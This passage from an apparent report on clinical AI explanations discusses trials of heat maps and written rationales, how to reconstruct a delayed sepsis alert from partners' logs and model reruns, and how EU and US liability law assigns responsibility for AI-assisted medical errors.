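In this trial, clinicians who saw biased AI output did worse without heat maps than with them. The heat maps therefore did not cause the fall in performance, though they failed to prevent most of it. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), which gives the number of clinicians as 457, nonetheless cites the 9.1-point fall with biased AI and explanations in a passage on the counterproductive effects of transparency. The trial is now several years old, and newer models may be less prone to such errors, but greater accuracy does not make a heat map easier to read when the model is wrong.

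*A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (2026) compared heat maps with other formats by showing physicians one right and one wrong AI diagnosis in each. Across all formats, physicians trusted the false diagnosis in half of their responses. They made the most false diagnoses with heat maps. A box drawn around the finding, with a written report, did best, but 32% of diagnoses were still false and 20% partly false. The AI was wrong half the time by design, so a hospital with a good product should see far fewer errors. The ranking of the formats is therefore more informative than the percentages, although it is based on only two diagnoses per physician for each format.

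### Whether experience protects

Xu and colleagues tested both primary care physicians and the public, and the physicians seemed much harder to mislead. The 153 physicians, who had practised for six years on average, looked at photographs of skin conditions and typed up to three possible diagnoses. The AI was right on roughly 79% of the images. Without it, the physicians' first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, and AI advice raised this by 21.5 percentage points. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy hardly changed, whichever explanation they saw.

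Written reasons did not add to the benefit. The physicians gained 25.8 points with the prediction alone and 17.7 with a language model's reasons, but DHInsights notes that the difference was not statistically significant. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, MIT's article on the Nature Medicine study, Zewe says that clinicians performed best with only the prediction. This is true of the averages, but the trial does not establish that the reasons reduced the benefit.

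The lead author, quoted by Zewe, attributes the physicians' resilience to the fact that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against it, while a lay person may use the same explanation to form an opinion. This is plausible, but a physician who would have been wrong anyway loses no accuracy by following wrong advice. These physicians started at 11.5% accuracy, so their accuracy had little room to fall. Counting how often they switched to the AI's wrong diagnosis would better test whether they recognised its errors.

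The 320 medical students who did the same task relied on the AI more than the physicians did, which gives some support to the conclusion in Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* that resilience grew with clinical experience. However, the study's measure of deference has a weakness. Xu and colleagues count a participant as deferential if every correct answer came on an image that the AI also got right, and each participant saw only two or three images with wrong predictions. Someone who did not recognise the conditions in those images would count as deferential even if she had ignored the AI.

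Khanna's results suggest that ability alone is not enough. Among the quarter of students who were most accurate before seeing the advice, reasons lowered accuracy by 10.0 points when the AI was wrong and raised it by 4.2 when the AI was right. At the AI's overall accuracy, these effects nearly cancel out. The least accurate quarter lost only 2.6 points when the AI was wrong and gained 5.2 when it was right. The more accurate students had more correct answers to abandon, while Xu's physicians were in the opposite position.

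These participants were still students, but experienced clinicians have also followed wrong advice. The accuracy of Jabbour's clinicians fell by 11.3 percentage points when they saw the biased model's predictions. Most of Spitzer's radiologists who saw a list of five diagnoses followed GPT-4's first choice when it was wrong. Experience probably helps most when a doctor knows the particular problem well enough to form a firm opinion before seeing the advice, so a hospital should not count on a senior doctor to catch errors in a field she rarely sees.

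### Who answers first

Half of Xu's participants gave their own diagnosis before they saw the AI's, and half saw the AI's first. Final accuracy did not differ between the two orders for physicians or the public. But seeing the AI's diagnosis first tended to increase the share of deferential participants. Among physicians, this share rose most, by 19 percentage points, when they were given a language model's reasons.

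Spitzer and colleagues cite earlier research that seems to show the opposite. There, suggestions improved doctors' accuracy when they came before the doctor had formed a hypothesis, but did little afterwards. The two findings are compatible because early advice has more influence, whether it is right or wrong. A department might therefore want early suggestions from a system that is nearly always right, but want doctors to form their own opinion first if the system often makes errors.

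Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. This would suit triage fairly well, because a nurse could enter an urgency level before seeing the software's, which would take a few extra seconds. It is harder to do with sepsis alerts, because an alert about a patient nobody has yet examined should not wait for a doctor's opinion. In practice, doctors have often formed an opinion before the alert, as clinicians' early orders for tests and antibiotics at the University of Michigan's hospital suggested.

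Order and reasons also affect how sure people feel, and a confident doctor is less likely to repeat a test or ask a colleague. Khanna and colleagues measured how far students concentrated their percentages on one medicine, on a scale from 0.2 (all five equal) to 1 (certainty). When the AI was wrong, the average rose from 0.84 without reasons to 0.89 with them. Xu's physicians responded in a way that is more useful to a department. Their confidence was a better guide to whether they were right when they had a language model's reasons (a correlation with accuracy of 0.49) than when they had no AI (0.08). Both results can hold because people can become surer on average while also getting better at distinguishing their good answers from their bad ones.

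### From vignettes to a working department

The radiologists in Spitzer's study had no time limit and had to spend at least ten seconds on each case. The step-by-step explanations averaged 189 words, which take about 50 seconds to read at 230 words a minute. The plain output averaged 63 words, or about 16 seconds. A radiologist at home has time for the extra reading on 20 cases, but a doctor with a full waiting room may read only the diagnosis, in which case the explanation can't help or mislead her.

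Time pressure could also make explanations more dangerous if doctors accept them instead of making their own assessment. Khanna and colleagues expect busy practitioners to be more susceptible to this than the students in their experiment, but they did not test it. Clinicians who used the TREWS sepsis alert had too little time to explore the list of factors that influenced it, so busy clinicians seem at least as likely to skip an explanation as to be persuaded by it.

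In one respect, vignettes probably make errors harder to catch than they are in practice. The physicians in Xu's study had only a photograph, with no history and no patient to examine. The doctor treating the 71-year-old woman at 02:10 can ask whether she has had a seizure, look at her chart and repeat the lactate. If the screen shows that lactate drove the score, the doctor has a specific fact to check. Vignettes cannot show how often doctors would check it, or how often they would find the mistake.

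The experiments also gave participants advice on every case, so they could not test whether people miss problems that a system does not flag. A doctor used to well-explained alerts may be quicker to assume that a patient without one is safe. To test this, researchers would need to include seriously ill patients for whom the software gives no alert.

The AI's error rate matters too. The AI was wrong on 17% of the photographs in Xu's test of the public and on half of the images in *A User-Centric Analysis*. Doctors who use a fracture detector that is wrong once in 50 films may stop looking for mistakes. Doctors who receive mostly false sepsis alerts may stop reading the explanations. Neither habit would develop in a single session of 12 or 20 cases.

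Evaluations in working departments deal with some of these problems. Taylor's study of a triage tool, for example, measured nurses working with real patients. But it compared nurses who had the tool with nurses who did not, so it cannot show what an explanation adds. To test that, a hospital would have to randomly send some alerts with an explanation and some without, while keeping the model and threshold the same.

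Such a trial need not be enormous. Suppose doctors currently override 40% of false sepsis alerts, and the hospital hopes that explanations will raise this to 50%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change, using the usual 5% significance level, the number of false alerts needed in each group is about

7.84 × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5) ÷ 0.1² ≈ 384

The imaginary department has 95 false alerts per 1,000 patients, so it would need about 8,100 patients. It would need more if a few doctors handled most of the alerts, because each doctor tends to respond to alerts in similar ways.

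The hospital would also have to watch for true alerts that doctors wrongly override. With 40 true alerts per 1,000 patients, the same trial would include only about 160 true alerts in each group. It could reliably detect a change of about 15 percentage points in how often doctors act on them, for example from 60% to 75%, but might miss a smaller one. A trial large enough to show that explanations help doctors dismiss false alarms could therefore be too small to show whether explanations also lead doctors to dismiss more patients with sepsis.

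## What technical partners must supply to reconstruct an output

A trial of explanations in a working department needs records of what the software calculated and what each doctor saw and did. A reviewer needs the same records after a patient comes to harm, and nobody can know in advance which cases will need review. Reconstructing an output means establishing which inputs, model version and settings produced it, and what appeared on the clinician's screen. This usually takes several organisations, because each technical partner holds something the others lack.

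| Partner | What it alone holds |
|---|---|
| Supplier | The model, its training data and the history of changes to it |
| Records company | The data feeds that carry results to the software, and the log of which alerts appeared on which screen |
| Model host | The version that was actually running, and server logs of what went in and came out |
| Hospital data team | Local settings such as the threshold, the mappings, and the results of monitoring |
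| Outside evaluator | No records, but no stake in the findings either |

A mapping links each of the hospital's codes to the test it stands for. If the laboratory gives lactate a new code and nobody updates the mapping, the software treats lactate as unmeasured. The supplier cannot see this from its own copy of the model.

One company may fill several roles, as Epic does by supplying both records software and a sepsis model. The reviewer then has fewer parties to write to, but the company is investigating itself.

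### Replaying the 02:10 alert

Suppose the 71-year-old woman became much sicker after her sepsis alert, and the hospital wants to know why the alert came so late. It should first write to every partner, that same day, asking each to suspend automatic deletion and keep a copy of the version in use, because server logs may last only a few weeks. The hospital's own data team should copy the threshold, mappings and feed settings before anyone repairs the fault, since a repair can erase evidence of it. An opinion piece in Becker's Hospital Review recommends an incident playbook that sets out in advance whom to notify, when to pause the tool, how to review other patients and how to involve suppliers.

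The reviewer next needs the inputs as the software received them. The current chart may not match them, because the laboratory may since have corrected a result or a nurse may have entered a reading late. In this invented case, the partners' logs record the following sequence.

| Time | Event | Where the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| 00:50 | Nurse records low blood pressure | Patient's record |
| 01:20 | Laboratory files the lactate | Laboratory system |
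| 01:25 to 02:05 | Nine scores of 12%, all without the lactate | Score log |
| 01:35 | Doctor opens the lactate result | Record's access log |
| 02:05 | Nurse records a faster breathing rate | Patient's record |
| 02:09 | Software receives the lactate | Model host's server log |
| 02:10 | Score of 40%, and the alert appears | Score log and alert log |
| 02:25 | Doctor orders antibiotics | Patient's record |

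The software scored her every five minutes, so an hourly schedule cannot explain the delay.

The host's log also shows that version 4.2 of the model was running at 02:10, and the hospital's settings show a threshold of 30%. The supplier's release notes alone could suggest the wrong version, because a hospital may install an update days or weeks after its release.

The host then reruns version 4.2 on the recovered inputs and gets 40%. A result of 36% would have meant that an input, a setting or the version was wrong, and somebody would have had to find out which before going on. Two errors could still cancel out and produce a single match by coincidence, so the reviewer should also check that the earlier inputs reproduce the logged scores of 12%.

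With the lactate removed, the 02:10 record scores 12% and raises no alert. The technicians have to leave the result missing as the live system would, because the model would treat a zero as a real and unusually low lactate. The lactate and the faster breathing rate were both new to the 02:10 score, so another rerun includes the lactate but keeps the earlier breathing rate. This gives 38%, so the lactate would have set off the alert without any change in her breathing.

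The lactate result spent 49 of the 50 minutes between filing and the alert in the data feed, and the other minute waiting for the next scheduled score. The records company's log shows that the message entered a queue at 01:20 and stayed there until someone restarted the connection at 02:09. These times assume that the clocks agree. If the laboratory's clock was four minutes fast, the laboratory filed the result at 01:16 and the delay was 54 minutes. Some servers also keep Coordinated Universal Time instead of local time, and a local time of 01:20 is ambiguous on the night the clocks go back because it occurs twice.

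The faulty feed may not fully explain the harm, because the doctor opened the lactate result at 01:35 and so could have known about it 35 minutes before the alert. The access log proves only that the result was on his screen, so the reviewer should ask him what he made of it. She also needs a copy of the alert page as he saw it, including any warning about the missing temperature.

The same fault probably affected other patients. To find them, the data team can calculate the delay between filing and receipt for every result that passed through the feed that night. Suppose it finds 31 late lactate results, and reruns show that three other alerts should have come sooner and that one man went home before his result reached the software. A search of the alerts alone would have missed him because he never had one.

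The report should separate what the records show from what the reviewer infers. The records show that the lactate reached the software 49 minutes late, and that the model gives 40% with it and 12% without it. The reviewer can infer that a working feed would have produced an alert at about 01:25, and this inference is strong because the reruns support it. It is much less certain that an earlier alert would have led to earlier antibiotics, since the doctor had already opened the result and did not order them until 02:25. Whether earlier antibiotics would have helped her is a medical question that cannot be settled by rerunning the model.

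### When the system is a language model

For a language model, the partners have more to preserve. The reviewer needs the whole prompt, including instructions from the supplier that the doctor never sees, and the text of any documents the system retrieved. A link to the hospital's sepsis guideline is not enough if somebody has revised the guideline since. She also needs the settings that control how randomly the software picks each token, and the exact version identifier, because one product name may refer to several models over time.

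Even then, a rerun may produce a different answer. Setting the randomness to zero reduces the variation but may not remove it, because rounding differences on the server can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks. If a model gives a dangerous answer in 5% of runs, 20 reruns have a 36% chance of never producing it (0.95²⁰), and it takes 59 reruns to bring that chance below 5%. Failing to reproduce an answer is therefore weak evidence that the doctor misremembered it, and proving what the model wrote requires a stored copy of the output.

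Model hosts also withdraw old versions. Once a version is withdrawn, nobody can rerun the case on it, and a newer model's answer to the same prompt is evidence only about the newer model. A hospital can ask for enough notice to finish its open reviews, or choose a model whose files it can store itself. Prompts contain patients' notes, so a hospital may well require the host to delete them immediately, in which case the hospital has to keep its own copy.

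### Sepsis Watch and the algorithmic audit

Reconstruction is easier when the partners already work together. In 2018, the emergency department at Duke University Hospital in North Carolina began using Sepsis Watch, a deep-learning system that estimates the risk of sepsis. *The human body is a black box* (Sendak, Elish and colleagues, 2020) describes how Duke's innovation institute developed the system with the hospital's clinicians and technical staff. Specialist nurses watch the scores on a separate screen and telephone the emergency doctor about high-risk patients. The team put less effort into making the model's calculation understandable than into defining the problem with clinicians, building relationships with them, respecting their discretion and acting on their feedback. The Model Facts label for sepsis came from the same work.

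At Duke, one institution fills most of the roles in the table, so a reviewer there should not have to wait for a separate company to release its logs. But the people best placed to investigate the system are also the ones who built it, which makes an outside evaluator more important. It is also difficult to reconstruct what the doctor knew, because part of it came from the nurse by telephone and is recorded only if she writes it down.

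A reconstruction deals with one output, whereas *The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu and colleagues, 2022) sets out a method for examining a system's errors more generally. The auditor defines the clinical task, maps what could go wrong, collects the documents, data and model, tests the model, and then considers how to reduce the risks. The tests include searching the errors for patterns, measuring performance in subgroups and altering inputs to provoke failures. Liu and colleagues regard the audit as a joint responsibility of developers and users.

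For the mapping, they borrow failure modes and effects analysis from engineering. In its usual form, a team rates each possible failure from 1 to 10 on three scales and multiplies the ratings:

risk priority = severity × likelihood × difficulty of detection

A late lactate might score 8 × 3 × 9 = 216. A complete breakdown of the sepsis software might score only 8 × 2 × 1 = 16, because staff would notice a blank screen at once. The multiplication is too crude to show that the late lactate is 13.5 times as serious, but it does draw attention to failures that nobody on the ward can see.

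### What suppliers have to disclose

In the United States, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies records software, and hospitals need certified software for some Medicare programmes. From January 2025, ONC's HTI-1 rule required certified products that supplied a predictive tool to give users 31 "source attributes". Nonalgorithmic's blog post *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists what they covered: who built the tool and paid for it, its intended use and population, its known risks, its training data, its validation and performance, and the plans for maintaining it. The California Attorney General's Office (2026) argued that such details can reveal whether a system is likely to reach biased or incorrect conclusions. However, the rule had a large gap, because it did not cover predictive tools that a developer's customers built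 or installed outside the certified product (Hooper Lundy).

ONC has withdrawn the requirement in its HTI-5 final rule, which it published on 28 October 2026 and which takes effect on 28 December. Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) reports that ONC had proposed to remove 34 of the scheme's 60 criteria but removed only 14. As proposed, however, it removed every source attribute and the developers' duty to manage the risks of their predictive tools. TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* reports that the American Hospital Association had asked ONC to keep this part of the scheme unchanged.

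Nonalgorithmic summarises ONC's reasons: clinicians rarely opened the information during care, compliance discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026) reports that ONC may return to AI oversight in its next rule, but it is unclear whether that would include new disclosure requirements.

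ONC is probably right about clinicians, since the TREWS users had no time for such details either. But hospital purchasing committees and safety teams did have a use for them, as some commenters on the rule pointed out. Like the Model Facts label, the 31 attributes could not have revealed one patient's late lactate, but without them a reviewer loses a standard statement of the supplier's claims to compare with how the tool behaved. The FDA's device rules still apply to sepsis alerts. Nonalgorithmic points out that many other decision-support tools fall outside those rules, so for those tools a hospital will have to rely mostly on its contract.

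In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI published voluntary guidance on the responsible use of AI. It advises hospitals to set up formal oversight, ask suppliers about testing, known risks and bias, monitor tools after installation, and report safety events confidentially so that other hospitals can learn from them. A hospital that followed the guidance would be much better prepared for a review, but would still have to decide what to log for each score.

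England has two binding safety standards for health software in general, DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for the organisations that put the software into use. Each party must appoint a registered clinician as its clinical safety officer and keep a hazard log that lists what could go wrong, how it could harm a patient and what the party has done about it. Each must also write a safety case, a reasoned argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. These documents would let the reviewer check whether anyone had foreseen a delayed blood result and what safeguard they had promised, such as an alarm when the data feed stops, but they would not reproduce the 02:10 alert.

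### Obstacles and the contract terms that address them

According to Legal 500, hospitals and other providers warned ONC that suppliers might bring back some of the withdrawn features as paid extras. A hospital should therefore agree on the price of disclosure and help with incidents before it signs a contract. Nonalgorithmic suggests writing the 31 attributes into the purchase agreement and requiring them again with every update.

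Suppliers often object that the information is a trade secret. Dekker (2022), in *The Impact of Explainable Machine Learning on Innovation in Healthcare*, explains that secrecy can cover a model's weights, other parameters and validation data. Developers value secrecy because copyright protects the code but not the algorithm, and a patent requires them to publish how the invention works. Dekker thinks that having hospitals sign strict non-disclosure agreements would become burdensome as AI spreads, but she accepts disclosing the model to the regulator alone as reasonable.

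Disclosure to the regulator would not help a hospital with one patient's case. But reconstructing the 02:10 alert required version 4.2, a set of inputs and the resulting scores, and nobody outside the supplier and host had to see the model's weights. The contract can therefore give the hospital a right to have the exact version rerun on inputs of its choosing within a fixed number of days. Unlimited runs could let somebody copy the model from its outputs, so a supplier can fairly ask for a cap on runs and for confidentiality. A few hundred runs should be enough for most reviews of a risk score.

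A supplier that reruns its own model also has an interest in the result. In the example, it would benefit from finding that the feed was at fault, and the records company might disagree. A contract can let the hospital appoint an outside evaluator who chooses the inputs, watches the rerun and sees both companies' logs. It can also require the supplier to provide a hash whenever it installs a version. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from the model file, and it changes if even one weight changes. *Reducing misdiagnosis in AI-driven medical diagnostics* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2025) proposes recording hashes on a blockchain so that auditors can verify them. A hospital could get most of the benefit by storing the hashes itself. A matching hash proves that the file is the same, but the hospital still needs the host's logs to confirm that the server was running it.

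Missing logs are harder to deal with, because no contract can recover them. If the host had not recorded when the lactate arrived, the reviewer could only have tried different arrival times and reported which ones fitted the alert. The contract should list what each partner logs, how long it keeps the logs, and how the hospital gets a copy if it changes supplier. Partners should keep the logs for at least as long as patients have to bring a claim. The European Union's AI Act will require automatic logs for high-risk systems, but elsewhere a hospital may have to ask for them.

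Cost is a weak excuse for not logging risk scores. A department with 60,000 visits a year, six-hour stays and a new score every five minutes would generate 72 scores a visit, or about 4.3 million a year. At two kilobytes an entry, a year of logs would take up less than nine gigabytes, which many phones could store.

The logs should record what people decided as well as what the software did. Nonalgorithmic describes Medicare's trial of AI for approving treatments in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the figure rose to 84% after human review. Reviewers therefore approved 58% of the requests that the software had not (22 of every 38). This calculation would have been impossible if the programme had stored only the final decisions.

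Many hospitals have no data staff for this work. Li and colleagues write that few institutions have procedures for monitoring AI tools or responding to incidents. Small hospitals could share a data team or keep an outside evaluator on call. Their contracts can also require the supplier to do more of the work by delivering a standard incident package within a set time, in a form that a clinician can read. The package would contain the inputs with their times, the version, the threshold, every score and a copy of the screen. The terms in Becker's article would also help, especially notice of every change to the model and a duty to report incidents, because a small hospital might never notice by itself that a fault elsewhere also affects its patients.

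A hospital can test these terms with a drill. Once a year, it picks an old alert at random and asks every partner for its part of the reconstruction. If nobody can reproduce the score, the hospital learns which records are missing and can start keeping them for future alerts.

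## How explanation bears on responsibility and liability

The reconstruction of the 02:10 alert showed that the woman's lactate result reached the software 49 minutes late. Who should answer for the delay is a separate question. *Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) distinguishes legal liability, professional accountability, institutional governance and regulatory oversight. An explanation must meet different requirements for each.

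### Four kinds of responsibility

Legal liability determines whether somebody has to compensate the patient. If the patient sues the doctor, the court asks whether the doctor relied on the software reasonably, so the explanation that matters is the one the doctor saw, even if it didn't accurately reflect how the software reached its output. If the patient sues the supplier, the court may ask whether the product was defective. That depends on what the software did, which logs and reruns show better than the on-screen explanation does.

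Professional accountability concerns whether a clinician met the profession's standards, and a medical board can discipline a doctor even if no patient came to harm. The board will mostly want the doctor's own justification for what he did. KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care* reports that the Federation of State Medical Boards convened a group in October 2026 to start drafting recommendations on clinical AI for American boards.

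Institutional governance covers how the hospital chose, tested, connected and monitored the system. An explanation of one alert can start an inquiry into whether the deployment was sound, but the hospital then needs records from many patients. According to the American Medical Association (AMA), a doctors' organisation, a federal rule also requires American hospitals to make "reasonable efforts" to identify and reduce discriminatory harm from algorithms. A list of the model's inputs helps with this, although a model can discriminate without using race directly.

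Regulators decide whether a product may stay on sale and on what conditions. They need to know whether a fault could recur in other hospitals, so a cause traced in one case is useful to them mainly as a starting point for further investigation.

### How the traced cause shifts responsibility

The same late alert could have had several causes, and each would make a different party answerable.

| What the reconstruction finds | Who has most to answer for | Who else might |
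|---|---|---|
| The lactate waited in a stalled data feed | The records company that ran the feed | The hospital, if nobody monitored the feed |
| The laboratory changed its code for lactate and nobody updated the mapping | The hospital | The supplier, if its software gave no warning that lactate results had stopped |
| The model had the lactate at 01:25 but scored 28% | Possibly nobody, because any threshold misses some patients | The supplier, if the model did worse than it had claimed |
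| The screen showed an old temperature as if it were current | The supplier | The doctor, if he had an obvious reason to doubt it |
| The alert came at 01:25 and the doctor closed it unread | The doctor | The hospital, if constant false alerts had taught staff to do this |

The first row describes what the logs showed. They also showed that the doctor opened the lactate result at 01:35 and ordered antibiotics at 02:25. There was no alert for him to rely on, but he may have taken its absence as reassurance. Whether that was reasonable depends partly on whether the hospital had told him that the software could be missing a result he could already see.

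*New legal framework determines who's to blame for a rogue AI*, in The Brighter Side of News, describes a proposal by Martin Hilbert of the University of California, Davis, for tracing such choices. He divides them into five layers: the system's objective, its training, its deployment, the user's instructions and the care taken afterwards. The stalled feed falls under deployment and later care, but feature attribution would have directed attention to the model.

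Finding the fault does not prove that it caused the harm. Suppose 24% of patients like her develop organ failure if antibiotics start at 02:25, and 20% if they start at 01:40. If she developed organ failure, the chance that the delay made the difference is about

(24 − 20) ÷ 24 = 17%

American courts traditionally require the patient to show that negligence more likely than not caused the injury. On these figures, her claim would fail against every defendant, however clear the fault. Some states allow a claim for the lost chance of a better outcome.

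### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) classes systems as high-risk in two main ways. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including "emergency healthcare patient triage systems". The Act also classes AI as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and an outside body has to assess the device before sale. That should include most sepsis alerts and programs that read scans.

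Four articles bear directly on explanation. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. Article 13 requires suppliers to give deployers, such as hospitals, enough information to interpret the output, including the system's accuracy, its known risks and, where applicable, its ability to provide information relevant to explaining an output. Article 14 requires systems to be designed so that people can oversee and override them and remain aware of automation bias. Cognizant's *Who is accountable when clinical AI gets it wrong?* (2026) summarises Article 26 as requiring hospitals to follow the supplier's instructions, monitor the system, report serious incidents, keep its logs for at least six months and assign oversight to competent, trained people with the authority to act.

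These duties would not guarantee a good reconstruction. For medical systems, Article 12 sets out what the logs are for but does not list each item they must contain. A supplier might therefore log every score without logging when the lactate result arrived. Logs kept for only six months could also be gone by the time a patient learns of the problem a year later.

Article 86 gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of a high-risk system's role in an individual decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when a deployer bases the decision on the system's output, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights.

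The right to an explanation under Article 86 covers only the uses listed in Annex III, and one of those is excluded. A patient could invoke it over a triage level that kept her waiting, but probably not over a sepsis alert or a scan reading that is high-risk only as a medical device. The right also applies only to decisions based on the system's output. If the software raises no alert and the doctor never thinks about it, a hospital could argue that no such decision took place. Article 86 does not require the hospital to reveal how the model calculated its score, and an account of how the nurse used the score might be enough.

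Most of this does not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 86 depends on the high-risk classification, so patients probably cannot use it before December 2027.

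### The right to "meaningful information"

Data protection law already gives some patients a right to an explanation. Under Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people subject to certain automated decisions can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU Court of Justice interpreted this phrase on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), a case in which a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment.

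The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the personal data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The court suggested that explaining how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough. If a company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must submit the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests.

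For a triage score, such an answer might be "with a normal breathing rate, the system would have put you in the less urgent group". A hospital can produce it by rerunning the model with one input changed. An attribution list would be riskier, because the ruling concerns what the company actually applied, and a post-hoc explanation may not accurately reflect that.

The right applies, at a minimum, to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. A doctor who examines the patient and then decides on antibiotics is making the decision herself, so most sepsis alerts fall outside the right. Triage is less certain. In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21, 2023), the court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. If nurses accept the software's urgency level almost every time, a patient could argue that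 the software decides who waits.

A patient outside this category can still ask for a copy of her personal data, which would normally include any stored scores about her. She can learn little from a score of 12% at 01:25 without an explanation of the missing lactate, but she can then ask about that specific score.

### Defective products under the new EU rules

The revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) makes it easier to claim compensation from manufacturers. EU countries must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products placed on the market or put into service after that date. Older products remain under the 1985 directive. The new directive expressly counts software as a product, wherever it runs.

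The patient has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A missed case does not by itself make a system defective, because nobody is entitled to expect a system with a stated sensitivity of 80% to catch every septic patient.

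Under Article 9, if she presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate. The court can also protect trade secrets and require the defendant to present the evidence in a form that is easy to understand. For the 02:10 alert, she could already point to the unexplained 50-minute gap between the laboratory's filing time and the alert, and then seek the logs.

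Under Article 10, a court must presume that the product was defective in three situations:

1. The defendant fails to disclose the evidence.
2. The product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of harm.
3. An obvious malfunction caused the damage during ordinary or reasonably foreseeable use.

The article also helps a patient when the technology's complexity makes it excessively difficult, even after disclosure of evidence, to prove that the product was defective or that the defect caused her harm. If she shows that what she has difficulty proving is likely, the court must presume it. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

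This gives suppliers a reason to keep good records. A company that can rerun the exact version and show that the model behaved as documented can try to rebut the presumption. Saying only that the model is too complex to explain may help the patient's case. But the duty to disclose covers evidence at the defendant's disposal, so a company that deleted its logs after the AI Act's six-month retention period may argue that it has nothing to hand over. The patient has three years to sue from when she knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and the party liable. The outer limit is normally ten years, or 25 if the injury was slow to emerge.

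Each country's law still governs negligence claims against the doctor or hospital. The European Commission proposed a directive to ease fault-based claims involving AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

| EU rule | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|
| GDPR right to meaningful information | In force, with the court's 2025 interpretation |
| Revised Product Liability Directive | For products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026 |
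| AI Act duties for listed uses, including triage | From 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act duties for AI in medical devices | From 2 August 2028 |

### American negligence law

In an American malpractice case, the patient must show that the doctor fell below the standard of a reasonably competent doctor in similar circumstances, and that this failure caused the patient's injury. State law governs most such cases, and both sides usually call expert witnesses to describe the standard. Courts generally apply the same test whether or not the doctor used AI.

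A doctor who follows wrong advice from the software is not negligent merely because the advice was wrong, but cannot excuse poor care by pointing to the software. In the case of the 58-year-old man with chest pain, the language model favoured reflux. If competent emergency doctors would have ordered repeat blood tests before sending him home, a doctor who skipped them because the model's rationale was convincing has probably been negligent. The same standard applies to overriding the software. The doctor who discounts a sepsis alert for the collapsed marathon runner has a sound medical reason, and a note of that reason written at the time would be good evidence.

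In 2019, Price, Gerke and Cohen pointed out that this test encourages doctors to provide standard care whatever the AI recommends. A doctor who follows AI advice to depart from standard care risks liability if the patient is injured, but she is normally safe if she rejects unusual advice that would have helped. That could change if using a particular system becomes standard care.

A fuller explanation can increase a doctor's liability. If the screen at 02:10 showed "no temperature since triage" and he didn't take one, the patient's lawyer can show that he had a warning. A misleading screen strengthens both his defence and the case against the supplier. Hospitals and suppliers could therefore shift responsibility to doctors by displaying more warnings than anyone can read. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system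 they barely control. A fair judgement depends on whether a competent doctor would have noticed the warning in the time available, which the stored copy of the screen helps to establish.

The patient may also sue the hospital for its own failings or those of its staff, and may sue the supplier under product liability law, though American courts have not settled when software counts as a product. Experts convened by the medical journal JAMA warned that injured patients would struggle to prove fault, a defect or causation, Medical Brief reported.

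### What mock jurors made of the AI's error rates

Juries often decide whether a doctor met the standard of care. In 2025, Bernstein, Baird and colleagues tested how AI might affect jurors' views of a radiologist who had missed an abnormality. The sample was 1,334 American adults whose main language was English, according to 2 Minute Medicine. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that participants judged the radiologist more culpable if AI had detected the abnormality. According to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*, this effect was weaker when participants learned the AI's error rates.

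One such rate is the false discovery rate, the share of positive results that are wrong. In the imaginary department with 135 sepsis alerts, it is 95 of 135, or 70%. A juror who hears only that the doctor dismissed a computer's warning may think him reckless, but may find the dismissal reasonable after hearing that seven in ten such alerts are false. If the software had raised no alert, the relevant figure would be the false omission rate, the share of negative results that are wrong, which is 10 of 865, or 1.2%.

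Both figures describe the system as a whole and do not explain the individual output. A doctor's best defence may therefore be a local validation study, but only if one was done before the lawsuit. The rates also cannot show that the doctor was careful, because the 70% figure would help a doctor who dismissed every alert unread as much as one who examined the patient first.

A later study by the same team, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, varied how the radiologist worked. Its 282 participants read about a 50-year-old emergency patient whose brain bleed the AI had flagged but the radiologist had missed. 75% sided with the patient when the radiologist had read the scan once, with the AI's result, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it first alone and then again with the AI's result. Penn State notes that the research did not explore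 why. The patient's injury was the same in both cases, so perhaps two readings look more diligent.

These participants read short summaries, heard no expert witnesses or legal argument, and did not deliberate, so the percentages cannot predict verdicts. The experiments also did not test whether a heat map or written reasons would have changed the result. A radiologist who dismissed a correctly placed marker would plausibly look worse.

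### The AMA's October framework

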